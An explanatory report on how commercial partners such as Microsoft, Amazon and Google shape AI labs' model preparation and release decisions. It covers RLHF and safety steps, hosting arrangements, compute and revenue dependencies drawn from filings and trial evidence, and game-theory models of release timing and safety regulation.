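# How a commercial partner's release decisions affect an AI lab's safety practice

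## The steps between a trained model and a released product

AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic train the large models behind chatbots and coding assistants. They rely on larger companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, for money, computing power or customers. These commercial partners offer the labs' models in their own products or cloud services. For example, a programmer who uses Microsoft's coding assistant may be reading the output of a model that OpenAI trained. When one company trains a model and another releases it, this raises the question of who decides whether the model is safe enough.

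Several bodies can claim the authority to decide whether a model is released. OpenAI (2025) reported that its Safety and Security Committee oversees major releases and can delay one until OpenAI has resolved the safety concerns. Microsoft and Amazon have published their own safety policies, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes both in its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Microsoft and OpenAI also have a joint review board, described in Futurum Group's *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies*.

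Most of the evidence concerns Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI because Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in 2026, and lawyers brought private messages, emails and a memo to Microsoft's board into court, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) and GeekWire. The FTC, an American competition and consumer regulator, also studied Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, but it focused on competition. Outsiders know much less about how those companies make release decisions.

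### From base model to product

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and described it at two stages of its preparation, which makes it a convenient example. GPT-4 started as a base model, which has learned only to predict text. A base model commonly goes through seven steps before the public can use it.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who can perform it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | A base model, and prompts with example answers | A model that answers in the right form | Usually the lab; also a partner with a copy it can train |
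| RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) | The fine-tuned model, and people's comparisons of its answers | A model that more often gives answers people rate highly | Usually the lab; also a partner with a copy, or both together |
| Red-teaming | A working model or product, and testers who try to make it misbehave | A list of failures to fix, or a reason to wait | Both, each on its own version |
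| System prompt | Standing instructions placed before each conversation | A model with a role, a tone and some limits | Whoever builds the product, often the partner |
| Content filter | Users' messages and the model's answers | The same text, passed on, altered or blocked | Whoever runs the service or the product; both can filter |
| Limited release | The product and a small group of users | Reports of problems before the wide release | Whoever controls access |
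| Monitoring | Records of real use | Fixes, blocked accounts, sometimes a withdrawal | Whoever can see the traffic |

In practice, the steps between training and release don't follow a strict order. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF in production systems as an ongoing process in which developers keep updating the preference data, test prompts and safety policies. A lab can therefore have several versions of one model at the same time, some with much more safety training than others, so the version a partner receives can matter as much as the choice of model.

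### Imitation and reward

The two training steps are easiest to see in an older, smaller case. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI's base model GPT-3 was turned into a set of models called InstructGPT. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next piece of text on a web page, which is a different aim from following an instruction helpfully and safely. The researchers hired 40 contractors and, for supervised fine-tuning, trained GPT-3 to imitate the answers these contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts.

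For RLHF, the contractors ranked several model answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate program that predicts which answer a person would prefer. They then gave the fine-tuned model another 31,000 prompts without human answers, scored its responses with the reward model, and adjusted the fine-tuned model to produce responses that score higher.

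A reward model gives each answer a score, r. In the usual formulation, the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the choices people made. In the last stage, developers usually subtract a penalty if the model being trained drifts far from a reference version, so that it does not produce strange answers just because they score well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the comparisons are noisy and that people disagree. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their method fits a model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and do not claim that it captures human values in general.

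An invented exchange shows what the reward adds. A user writes, "I took two sleeping pills and I'm still awake. Can I take two more?" A base model might continue with another sleepless person's question, as often happens on a web forum. A model with supervised fine-tuning, which has imitated thousands of polite, orderly answers, might reply, "Yes, you can take two more. Avoiding screens also helps." This reply has the form of a good answer, and nothing in the imitation training marked it as bad, because the contractors wrote only answers to copy. During RLHF, the model produces replies like this alongside others such as "Please don't take more yet. Which pills are they, and how strong?" Raters prefer the second reply, the reward model scores it higher, and the dangerous reply becomes rarer. If the user insists, "My sister takes four. Just say yes," RLHF can also train the model to hold its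 position, provided that somebody collected comparisons of conversations in which the user pushes back.

*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise distinguishes fine-tuning, which trains a model on experts' answers, from reinforcement learning, which updates the model based on its own answers. Reinforcement learning can therefore correct mistakes that no expert would have thought to write down.

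Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. The safety gains were smaller. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful answers, and it did not improve significantly on two tests of social bias.

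Leaving out RLHF is not necessarily negligent. *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that developers often skip preference tuning when they train models for reasoning and agent work, where a program can check the result. A program can't check most of what a chatbot for the general public produces, so skipping the step there is a more serious decision.

A commercial partner sometimes takes part in training the model. Microsoft states in *Content risk mitigation strategies with Azure AI* that it collaborated with OpenAI on using RLHF and fine-tuning to build safety into the models, but it does not specify which company did what.

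### Tests and safeguards around the model

In its system card for GPT-4, the safety report that accompanied the model, OpenAI compared two versions. GPT-4-early was fine-tuned to follow instructions and had minimal safety measures. GPT-4-launch was tuned further to make it more helpful and less harmful. OpenAI had been working on the model and its release plan since early August, about seven months before the launch, and reported early feedback from more than 50 experts. It concluded that GPT-4-launch was significantly safer than GPT-4-early on the kinds of harmful content it had worked on, though some measures worked better than others. OpenAI was evaluating its own model, but the comparison shows how much two versions of one model can differ.

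The people who red-teamed GPT-4 did not decide whether to release it. OpenAI thanked them by name in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) and added that taking part did not mean endorsing its deployment plans. It also thanked Microsoft's Bing team and safety teams for their partnership on safe deployment. Microsoft therefore had some part in preparing GPT-4, but the acknowledgements do not show how large a part.

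The system prompt and the content filter leave the model itself unchanged. Microsoft calls the system prompt a system message and defines it as high-priority instructions and context that steer a chat model's responses. A safety version adds explicit limits and guidance on refusing. A developer can rewrite a system message in an afternoon, but the model may not follow it. Microsoft's *Content filtering in Azure AI Studio* describes a group of classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, which work outside the model and check both the user's prompt and the model's answer. Such filters are suited to catching slurs and threats, but they may well miss a polite answer that gives the wrong dose of a drug.

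For the last two steps, Microsoft's *Overview of responsible AI practices for Azure OpenAI models* advises developers to launch gradually to a limited set of people, prepare a way to roll the product back, and block harmful prompts and responses as close to real time as possible. The guide sorts safeguards into four layers: the model, the platform's safety system, the application, and what the company tells its users. The lab's training belongs to the model layer. When a partner runs both the platform and the application, the partner handles most of the other three layers, so even a well-trained model can be released in a product with weak safeguards.

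### Three ways to deliver a model

Who can perform a given step depends heavily on who runs the model. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, includes examples of three arrangements for running models.

A partner's product can send each request to a system that the lab operates, which lets the lab watch for misuse, change its safeguards or cut off access. For example, GitHub warns customers in documentation from July 2026 that when they use Claude Fable 5, Anthropic retains prompts and outputs to run classifiers that detect harmful use. The lab can also operate the service on the partner's hardware. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* explains that some Claude models run on Microsoft's cloud infrastructure, while Anthropic operates the service and reviews the content that its safety systems flag.

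A partner can also host a copy of the model and run it without the lab. Microsoft states in its data-privacy documentation that the OpenAI models on its Azure cloud do not interact with any OpenAI services, and that OpenAI has no access to customers' prompts or the models' answers. Microsoft filters content and runs automated checks for abuse, and any human reviewers are its employees. Some customers can get approval for lighter monitoring without human review. This arrangement protects customers' privacy, but it also means that OpenAI cannot directly see how its models fail on Azure and has to learn of failures from Microsoft or from users.

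A partner can also adapt a copy of the model by training it further. GitHub lists Raptor mini as a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, and Microsoft did the fine-tuning. GitHub (2025) then gradually released it as an experimental model in a public preview, which is a limited release under the partner's control. Adaptation makes the lab's tests less informative about the model people use. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 explicitly excluded custom fine-tuning from its scope, so someone has to test an adapted copy again. Microsoft evaluates the safety of models that customers fine-tune on Azure, but the service logs only whether a model may be deployed.

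GitHub applies its own content filter to the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in Copilot, in addition to any safeguards the labs use. It also offers Kimi K2.7 Code, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI has published for anyone to run. GitHub warns that this model may be less aligned than the others and carries a higher risk of harmful output. GitHub chose to offer the model in Copilot with that warning, and Moonshot receives none of the prompts.

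These arrangements have often been less clear than product documentation suggests. The forum post *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership* asks whether Microsoft's decisions would determine if unsafe AI reaches the public, and criticizes the two companies for not having made clear what access Microsoft has to OpenAI's models.

### Skipped, shortened, moved or done badly

A lab's safety posture is the safety training, tests, safeguards and release rules that it applies in practice, as opposed to those it announces. For instance, OpenAI has announced in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it does not deploy a model without further safeguards if the model's remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. Its posture is what it does when a model is due for release by a set date, and pressure from a partner could change that even if the framework stayed the same.

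The accusation that a company "cut corners" can mean either that it skipped a step or that it shortened one. A company skips a step when it releases a version on which nobody has performed it, and proving this takes a record or a witness. It shortens a step when it allows less time, fewer testers or fewer test cases. Dates alone are poor evidence of shortening, because a small update to a model that testers already know may need far less time than GPT-4's seven months.

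A step can also move to the other company, as abuse monitoring does when Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models. The partner may do it as well or better if it has more staff and knows the product. The main risk is that something gets missed in the handover. In its guide, Microsoft tells developers to read OpenAI's system card to learn how OpenAI prepared GPT-4. That is sensible for the model OpenAI launched, but a developer who fine-tunes a copy and relies on the card has skipped testing the new version, perhaps without noticing.

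A company can also carry out a step without fully solving the problem. InstructGPT had been through both kinds of training, yet on tasks where an answer should use only the supplied text, it still made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. OpenAI wrote that its preparations for GPT-4 had reduced the risks but not eliminated them. An alarming answer from a released chatbot is therefore weak evidence that anyone skipped a step.

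Formal reviews should be considered separately from the other steps because they check those steps. A company can train and test a model thoroughly, release it without the required review, and see it behave well in public. The company has still broken its rule, and was lucky or competent rather than careful. A model can also pass every review and still misbehave. If a partner releases an early version of a model, users of that version don't benefit from any safety training the lab added later, even if the lab skipped no steps.

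## What a lab depends on its partner for

A lab that wants another month of red-teaming can refuse to release its model. Refusing is harder if a partner can respond by withholding something the lab needs, or if the lab owes the partner money that it hopes to earn from new models. The partner might withhold computing power, capital, distribution (a route to customers) or permission to sell the models elsewhere, and some of these losses hurt the lab sooner than others. A late investment might not affect a rich lab for a year, while a partner that moves its customers to another model can cut the lab's sales within days.

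Much of the recent detail comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with American regulators before it first sells shares to the public. Companies must describe the risks to investors in an S-1, which gives them a reason to be frank about their partners. But they also routinely list remote risks, and thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls a lot of the text pro forma, so the figures and contract terms are better evidence than the warnings.

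### Computing power

Labs need computing power to train models, test them and answer customers' requests. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for developing future models and $2.4 billion on serving its customers, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Customers would lose Claude at once if a supplier switched off the machines that serve them. This is unlikely, because the supplier would probably break its contract and lose the income. Late delivery of new machines is more plausible. Over months, training runs would start later and safety researchers would compete with other teams for machines to run their tests.

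Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that Anthropic states in its filing that shifting its work to other providers would be "costly, time-consuming" and could make its computing less efficient. Anthropic uses chips designed by Amazon and Google, and software tuned for one kind of chip generally needs work before it runs well on another.

Long contracts protect a lab against a sudden cut-off, but they commit it to large payments. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon's cloud business, AWS, by April 2036. According to Mint's *Explained*, a "true-up" clause requires Anthropic to pay any shortfall, and Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract. The minimum averages about $900 million a month over ten years. If Anthropic held a model back for three months of extra safety work, its commitment to Amazon for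 that period would average about $2.75 billion, whatever its sales.

Anthropic's income is much less certain. Most customers pay by use, and many can leave with little or no notice. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest reported quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A delay would cost less than that figure suggests, since many customers would keep using the older model while they waited. Still, Anthropic wrote that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to pay for its commitments. Its contract with Amazon therefore gives it a financial reason to release models quickly, even if Amazon doesn't ask it to.

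Two facts make the pressure smaller than it looks from the headline sums. Anthropic pays as its suppliers deliver the capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*), so if a data centre opens late, the bill comes later too. Anthropic also had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. It could afford a three-month delay, but a lab with similar commitments and little cash might not be able to.

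### Capital

A partner can't take back money it has already invested, so its leverage comes from money it has not yet paid. Amazon has agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $15 billion in $5 billion portions, each dependent on Anthropic reaching a set amount of computing capacity. Google has promised another $20 billion if Anthropic meets performance targets. In *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Rijo (2026) examines the contracts filed with Anthropic's S-1 and reports that Google can tie its funding to Anthropic's revenue.

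A capacity milestone gives Anthropic little reason to rush a model, but a revenue target gives it more, because new models bring in sales. How much more depends on how hard the target is to reach, which outsiders can't tell because Anthropic redacted the revenue targets and the amounts of capacity. American rules allow this for confidential details that a company considers immaterial to investors.

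A missed $5 billion instalment would equal less than 4% of Anthropic's cash and short-term investments. OpenAI was in a weaker position in 2019, when it was a small research lab. According to GeekWire, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in the 2026 trial that nobody else had been willing to fund it. Nadella was defending Microsoft's investment, but a lab with a single large backer is clearly more vulnerable to a missed payment.

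A single contract can also make a lab dependent on its partner for both computing power and the credit to pay for it. Broadcom leases chips to Anthropic and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of the rent in notes, a form of debt, instead of cash. The notes normally carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a breach period.

### Distribution

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude through their clouds. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. Hindustan Times reports that these sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. That is roughly $7.8 billion of about $16.3 billion in total revenue. Some customers would buy directly from Anthropic if a cloud stopped offering Claude, but others prefer to buy everything through one account.

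A partner can reduce a model's sales while still offering it. Anthropic warned investors that cloud companies could favour their own models in pricing, placement, integration or access to computing capacity, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Because customers pay by use, worse placement would lower Anthropic's revenue almost immediately.

OpenAI's position in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word and Excel, is harder to judge. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in 2026, it called the model Copilot's "preferred model". Days earlier, Bloomberg had reported that Microsoft was using more of its own models in Word and Excel to save money. Republic World's *Amid Talk of a Widening Rift, OpenAI Declares GPT-5.6 the New Face* notes that OpenAI never explained what "preferred" meant or how Microsoft would divide the work among models. Most people who ask Copilot to summarise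 a document don't choose the model, so Microsoft can switch it without persuading them. If Microsoft did switch, OpenAI would lose users, though it might lose less money than expected because Microsoft no longer pays it a share of revenue.

Distribution also affects safety directly. Anthropic acknowledges that customer verification varies with how people access its models, and that this may limit its ability to keep out malicious users. To make checks stricter everywhere, it would probably need help from the companies that handle almost half of its sales.

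### Rights to the models

A licence lets a partner use or sell a lab's models. If the licence includes exclusivity, nobody else can sell or host them without the partner's permission. This restriction may not matter for years, but it becomes a problem when the lab outgrows the partner's data centres or a large customer insists on another cloud.

In a memo that leaked in April 2026, OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, wrote that the partnership with Microsoft had been foundational to OpenAI's success but had "also limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are". Windows Central's *The work we’re doing together remains ambitious* quotes the memo alongside the new contract terms the two companies announced days later.

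A long licence also protects the partner. Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, so it can keep selling the models it already hosts if OpenAI delays the next one. This may make Microsoft more patient, though it would still want the newer model if a competitor released a better one.

### How the Microsoft–OpenAI terms changed

| Date | Money | Computing power | Rights and sales |
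|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion | OpenAI may use only Azure, Microsoft's cloud | Microsoft becomes the exclusive supplier of OpenAI's technology to businesses |
| 2020 | | | Microsoft gets an exclusive licence to GPT-3 |
| 2023 | Microsoft invests a further $10 billion | | |
| October 2025 | Microsoft holds about 27% of the restructured company | OpenAI commits to buying $250 billion of Azure services | Microsoft has rights to 2032, and OpenAI's developer service stays exclusive to Azure |
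| 27 April 2026 | OpenAI's revenue-share payments run to 2030, up to a total cap; Microsoft stops paying a share to OpenAI | OpenAI may serve all its products from any cloud | Microsoft's licence runs to 2032 but becomes non-exclusive |

At first, OpenAI's money, computers and access to business customers all came from Microsoft. Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre* reports that the relationship grew tense as OpenAI needed more computing power than Microsoft could supply. The companies negotiated for almost a year before agreeing on the October 2025 restructuring.

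HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* values Microsoft's stake after the restructuring at about $135 billion, on a total investment of about $13.8 billion. The deal also removed the limits on Microsoft's returns. OpenAI gained some freedom over computing power but promised Microsoft $250 billion in return, and Microsoft remained OpenAI's exclusive partner for frontier models.

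The April 2026 amendment ended that exclusivity. Microsoft remains the primary cloud partner, according to OpenAI's statement, which Windows Central reproduces and Microsoft closely matched on its own site. OpenAI's products still ship first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support what they need. So OpenAI still has to consider whether Azure is ready when it plans a launch, even though it can sell the same product through Amazon or Google.

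OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue, up to a total cap, but neither company has published the percentage or the cap. Press reports put them at 20% and $38 billion. If both figures are right, OpenAI would reach the cap after another $190 billion of revenue. The payments would then stop, although Microsoft would still profit as a shareholder and a seller of computing power. Reaching the cap would therefore remove one of Microsoft's reasons to want OpenAI to release more products quickly.

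These terms were still in force in late October 2026, when Microsoft published its accounts for the quarter to September. Its stake in OpenAI had fallen from 25% in June to 24%, and Microsoft didn't explain why, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026).

### Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI

Microsoft also saw itself as the dependent company, according to Nadella's testimony at the trial. He called the decision to invest a "one-way door" and said Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" because it was outsourcing much of its core development work. Microsoft couldn't build two supercomputers, one for OpenAI and one for itself, so its own AI teams had to go without scarce machines.

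In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest another $10 billion in OpenAI, Nadella wrote in an email that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had chosen Microsoft to supply the operating system for its personal computer, and Microsoft went on to dominate the industry. Nadella testified that he wanted Microsoft to have access to the technology the partnership produced and to keep building its own knowledge. The licence therefore partly protected Microsoft against being overtaken by OpenAI in the same way.

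In January 2023, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent the board a memo that projected a $92 billion return on a cumulative investment of $13 billion. A footnote described a 20% annual increase from 2025, which could roughly double the return within four years. Nadella confirmed the figures in testimony but said the return could just as easily have been zero.

The email and the memo are stronger evidence than the testimony. Nadella and Smith wrote them before Musk sued, whereas Nadella testified as the head of a company on trial, which gave him a reason to stress the risks it had taken. The memo shows how much Microsoft hoped to gain, but a company expecting $92 billion has reasons both to launch products early and to avoid a scandal that could ruin the investment.

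By 2026 large sums were flowing from OpenAI back to Microsoft. Microsoft received $10 billion from its commercial agreements with OpenAI in the quarter to September, almost 11% of its sales. That was more than it made from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows PC licensing and Surface devices, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). OpenAI also owed Microsoft $7.2 billion for earlier business. Microsoft didn't separate the revenue share from OpenAI's cloud bills, so outsiders can't tell how much of the money depends on OpenAI's sales and how much on its use of cloud computing.

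Microsoft would now risk a ninth of its revenue if it threatened to cut off OpenAI's computing power. It might find other buyers for the machines, since Azure's sales grew 48% in a year. It has also prepared to use less OpenAI technology. At its Build conference in 2026, it presented seven of its own models, and it has started to offer one of them for coding in GitHub Copilot.

A lab can even restrict whom its suppliers sell to. A chip supplier discloses in *Risk Factors*, part of its share-offering document, that its agreement with OpenAI stops it from selling certain products and services to named competitors of OpenAI.

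### One partner or several

OpenAI and Anthropic now both rely on several large companies. According to HotHardware, OpenAI has a $38 billion computing agreement with AWS, a reported $300 billion arrangement with Oracle, and deals with Google Cloud and CoreWeave. In February 2026 it reached a $50 billion agreement with Amazon. Microsoft reportedly considered legal action over that agreement in March, and Microsoft and OpenAI ended their exclusivity in late April. To free itself from Microsoft, OpenAI thus had to renegotiate their contract as well as find a second partner.

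Anthropic has spread its dependence more evenly:

| Partner | Minimum computing commitment | Investment in Anthropic | Sells Claude through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | About $23 billion, plus $20 billion if Anthropic meets targets | Google Cloud |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | About $18 billion, plus up to $15 billion on conditions | AWS |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | Up to $5 billion, promised in November 2025 | Azure |

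Sean reports the commitments from Anthropic's amended filing. Google's minimum had been $114.5 billion in the filing of 26 October, about a week earlier. Most of the investment figures come from Hindustan Times, though Mint puts Amazon's investment so far at $13 billion. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists Microsoft's promise, which came with a $30 billion Azure commitment from Anthropic. Anthropic has also agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing power from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. *Who's getting Anthropic's compute spending?* (Bishop, 2026) puts the total for Anthropic's deals, including leased chips, at more than $750 billion.

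A lab with several partners can more easily refuse a demand from one of them. If Microsoft demanded an early release in return for a good position on Azure, Anthropic could refuse and still sell Claude through Amazon and Google. None of the three could cut off all of Anthropic's machines, money and customers, as Microsoft could have done to OpenAI in 2019. The two largest investors also can't outvote anyone. Amazon would own 14.7% of Anthropic after the planned share offering and Google 13.7%, all in non-voting shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*.

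But using one partner's capacity doesn't reduce what Anthropic owes another. It owes the three clouds at least $276 billion in total, whether or not it uses the machines. Anthropic describes the cloud companies as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", so a dispute with Google over one product could affect Anthropic's chip supply, funding and sales. Anthropic also warns that the cloud companies can see its pricing and commercial terms.

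The partners could also get into difficulty at the same time. The International Monetary Fund fears a "triple whammy" if AI earns less than expected, Yeni Şafak reports, in which share prices fall, debts become harder to repay and promised revenue never arrives. Partnering with Amazon, Google and Microsoft protects a lab well against demands from any one of them, but poorly against an industry-wide slump, because all three sell computing power to AI companies. In a slump, a lab with large fixed bills would have the strongest reason to shorten its tests, even if no partner asked it to.

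Adding partners probably makes each one less able to dictate a release, while the lab's own finances put it under more pressure to sell. The effect on safety practice still has to be largely inferred. The press accounts of Anthropic's filing describe no case in which Amazon, Google or Microsoft asked for an earlier release or a shorter test. Comparing OpenAI's releases before and after April 2026 might help, but OpenAI's models and its competitors changed over the same period, so the effect of the new contract would be hard to isolate.

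## Why lab and partner may prefer different release dates

A lab and its partner can agree about how risky a model is and still want to release it on different dates. Another week of safety work makes an accident after release less likely or less serious, but the delay also hurts each company, for example through lost sales or a head start for a rival. A company that cares only about money keeps waiting as long as another week reduces its own expected losses from an accident by more than the delay costs it. Both amounts may be very different for the lab and the partner.

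Companies pay for some of the harm their AI products cause. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026), a review of reported incidents, lists fines, compensation, legal costs and lost market share. Other harm falls on people outside the company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of intimate images made without consent, which harm victims psychologically and socially.

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares AI incidents with the risks that the companies involved disclosed to American securities regulators. The disclosures covered half of the matched incidents and described risks to the companies rather than harm to the people affected. The other half may have cost the companies nothing, or they may have failed to disclose a real financial risk.

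### An invented example

Suppose that a model would cause expected harm of 100 if a company released it today, and that each week of safety work removes about 39% of the harm that remains. After t weeks, the expected harm is 100e^(−0.5t). Each week of delay costs a company c, and the company pays for a share s of any harm. It chooses t to minimise:

ct + 100s·e^(−0.5t)

The first term grows by c every week. The second shrinks fastest at first, because the early weeks of work fix the most. The company stops when another week would cost as much as it saves, which happens at t = 2 ln(50s/c).

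In an example with invented numbers, the lab and the partner would each pay for 40% of the harm, and outsiders would bear the other 20%. A week's delay costs the partner 10, perhaps because it has already announced a product, but costs the lab only 2.

| Who chooses the date | Weekly cost of delay | Share of harm counted | Weeks of safety work | Expected harm left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The partner alone | 10 | 40% | 1.4 | 50 |
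| The lab alone | 2 | 40% | 4.6 | 10 |
| Both, minimising their joint costs | 12 | 80% | 2.4 | 30 |
| Both, also counting harm to outsiders | 12 | 100% | 2.9 | 24 |

The partner releases the model three weeks earlier than the lab would, although it pays for as much of the harm as the lab does. The only reason is that each week of delay costs the partner five times as much, so the lab's preference for a later date isn't evidence that it is more conscientious.

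Releasing after 2.4 weeks would cost the two companies 53 in total, compared with 57 at the partner's preferred date of 1.4 weeks and 63 at the lab's preferred date of 4.6 weeks, so they have a reason to bargain. Moving from 1.4 to 2.4 weeks would cost the partner about 2 and save the lab about 6, so both would gain if the lab paid the partner 4 to wait the extra week.

Sharing revenue can have the same effect without a separate payment for every launch. If the companies split the cost of delay equally, each loses 6 a week and both choose to wait 2.4 weeks. They now agree on a date, but they still ignore the harm to outsiders. They would wait the full 2.9 weeks only if a court or regulator made them pay for the remaining 20%.

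The direction of the payments also affects how much the two companies disagree. Suppose that the only cost of delay is lost revenue and that the lab pays the partner 20% of its revenue. A week's delay now costs the lab 1.6 and the partner 10.4. The lab would wait 5.1 weeks and the partner only 1.3, so they disagree more than before. If the lab were the one losing more from a delay, the same payment would bring their preferred dates closer together. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue, and since April 2026 Microsoft has paid no share in return. Whether this makes the two companies agree more or less depends on which of them loses more from a delay, which their published accounts don't show.

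The example leaves out users, who lose something when a useful model arrives late. If they lose 3 for each week of delay, the best date for everyone falls from 2.9 to 2.4 weeks, which is the date the companies would choose together. If they lose more than that, the companies wait too long. A later release is therefore not always better for the public.

It also assumes that both companies know how quickly safety work reduces harm. In reality they would have to guess, and their guesses might differ, since the lab knows the model better and the partner knows its customers better. A small lab might also ignore the worst accidents, because it can't lose more money than it has.

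Finally, a company can release a model to some users before others. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) analyses models that can find security flaws in software, and includes the option of giving a new model to defenders first while attackers have only the previous generation. A lab and a partner might settle a disagreement about the release date by limiting who gets the model early.

### Bargaining over revenue and effort

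The example took the contract as given. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) models how two companies agree on one. A "generalist" builds a general-purpose model, and a "specialist" adapts it for a particular use. These roles correspond to a lab and a partner that develops the lab's model further.

The lab and the partner first bargain over δ, the lab's share of the revenue. The lab then pays to develop the model to some level of performance. The partner can pay to improve it further, sell it unchanged or walk away. Better performance brings in more revenue. In the paper's illustration, the lab gets 80% of the revenue and develops the model to a performance level of 21, and the partner raises it to 25. If the model then earns 25 in revenue, the lab receives 20 and the partner 5.

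Each company anticipates what the other will do, so the researchers solve the game backwards, from the partner's last decision to the opening bargain. In one version, costs rise with the square of the improvement. The lab builds to a level of δ/(2c₀) and the partner adds (1 − δ)/(2c₁), where δ is the lab's share of revenue and c₀ and c₁ measure how expensive improvements are for the lab and the partner. Giving one company more of the revenue therefore leads it to do more of the work and the other to do less.

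Even a lab that could dictate the terms may not want all the revenue, because the partner's share pays for improvements that increase the total. If improvements cost the partner half as much as they cost the lab, a lab with complete bargaining power does best by keeping two-thirds of the revenue.

When a lab has several partners, each falls into one of three groups. Contributors improve the model before selling it, free-riders sell it as it is, and abstainers make no deal. A partner free-rides when the model is already profitable and a little more work on it would cost more than it would earn. Someone who resells a lab's model without further testing might be making the same calculation.

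The paper is about performance, though, and doesn't cover accidents or release dates. It also assumes that each company knows the other's costs. Applying it to safety requires assuming that customers pay more for a safer model. If they do, a larger share of revenue gives the lab a reason to do more safety work. If customers can't tell which model is safer, that larger share mostly gives the lab a reason to sell sooner.

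### How a weak safety rule can backfire

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) adds safety and a regulator to this game. The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for the lab, the partner or both. The companies then bargain and invest in turn as before, and if either walks away, both get nothing. In the simplest version, the companies invest only in safety, and a safer product earns more.

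If the lab and its partner have equal costs and split the revenue equally, then without any rule the lab brings the model to a safety level of 0.25 and the partner raises it to 0.5. Each company makes a profit of about 0.19.

Now suppose the regulator requires only the partner to reach a safety level of 0.49, which the product already exceeds. The lab knows that the partner must do any work the lab leaves undone, so by the paper's formulas the lab's best choice is to do nothing. The partner does all the work, stops at 0.49 and makes almost no profit, while the lab's profit rises to about 0.25. In the paper's own worked example, the companies also renegotiate their revenue split, and safety again ends up at 0.49.

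The small fall from 0.5 to 0.49 comes with a large shift in who does the work. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this kind, some weak rule has this effect for any revenue split that gives both companies a share. The effect is larger when the lab takes more of the revenue. It can't occur if the required level is at or above what the companies would have reached without the rule.

Regulating both companies can do much better. If the lab must reach 0.5 and the partner must reach 1, safety doubles from its unregulated level and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Both would have gained from doing this work voluntarily, but they couldn't trust each other to do it, because the partner would have earned more by stopping early once the lab had done its part. The rule prevents the partner from stopping early, and a contract requiring both companies to do specific tests might too, if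 each could check on the other and enforce the contract.

The researchers also simulated 49,686 games in which the companies chose performance as well as safety, and found both effects again, so the result doesn't depend on one particular set of numbers. But every simulation used the same kind of cost function and assumed that companies obey the rules.

A later model casts doubt on how general the backfiring is. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, considers one AI provider that sells a model to several competing firms. The provider decides how much safety training to do and bargains with each firm over its fee. The firms can then add their own safety training before they compete for customers. When the provider does more, the firms do less, but total investment in safety doesn't fall. A minimum safety standard for either the provider or the firms never lowers that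 total.

Tsoy says the results differ because the earlier paper models costs more simply and its firms don't compete directly. Backfiring is therefore possible, depending on the details of the market. Neither paper tests its model on data from actual companies.

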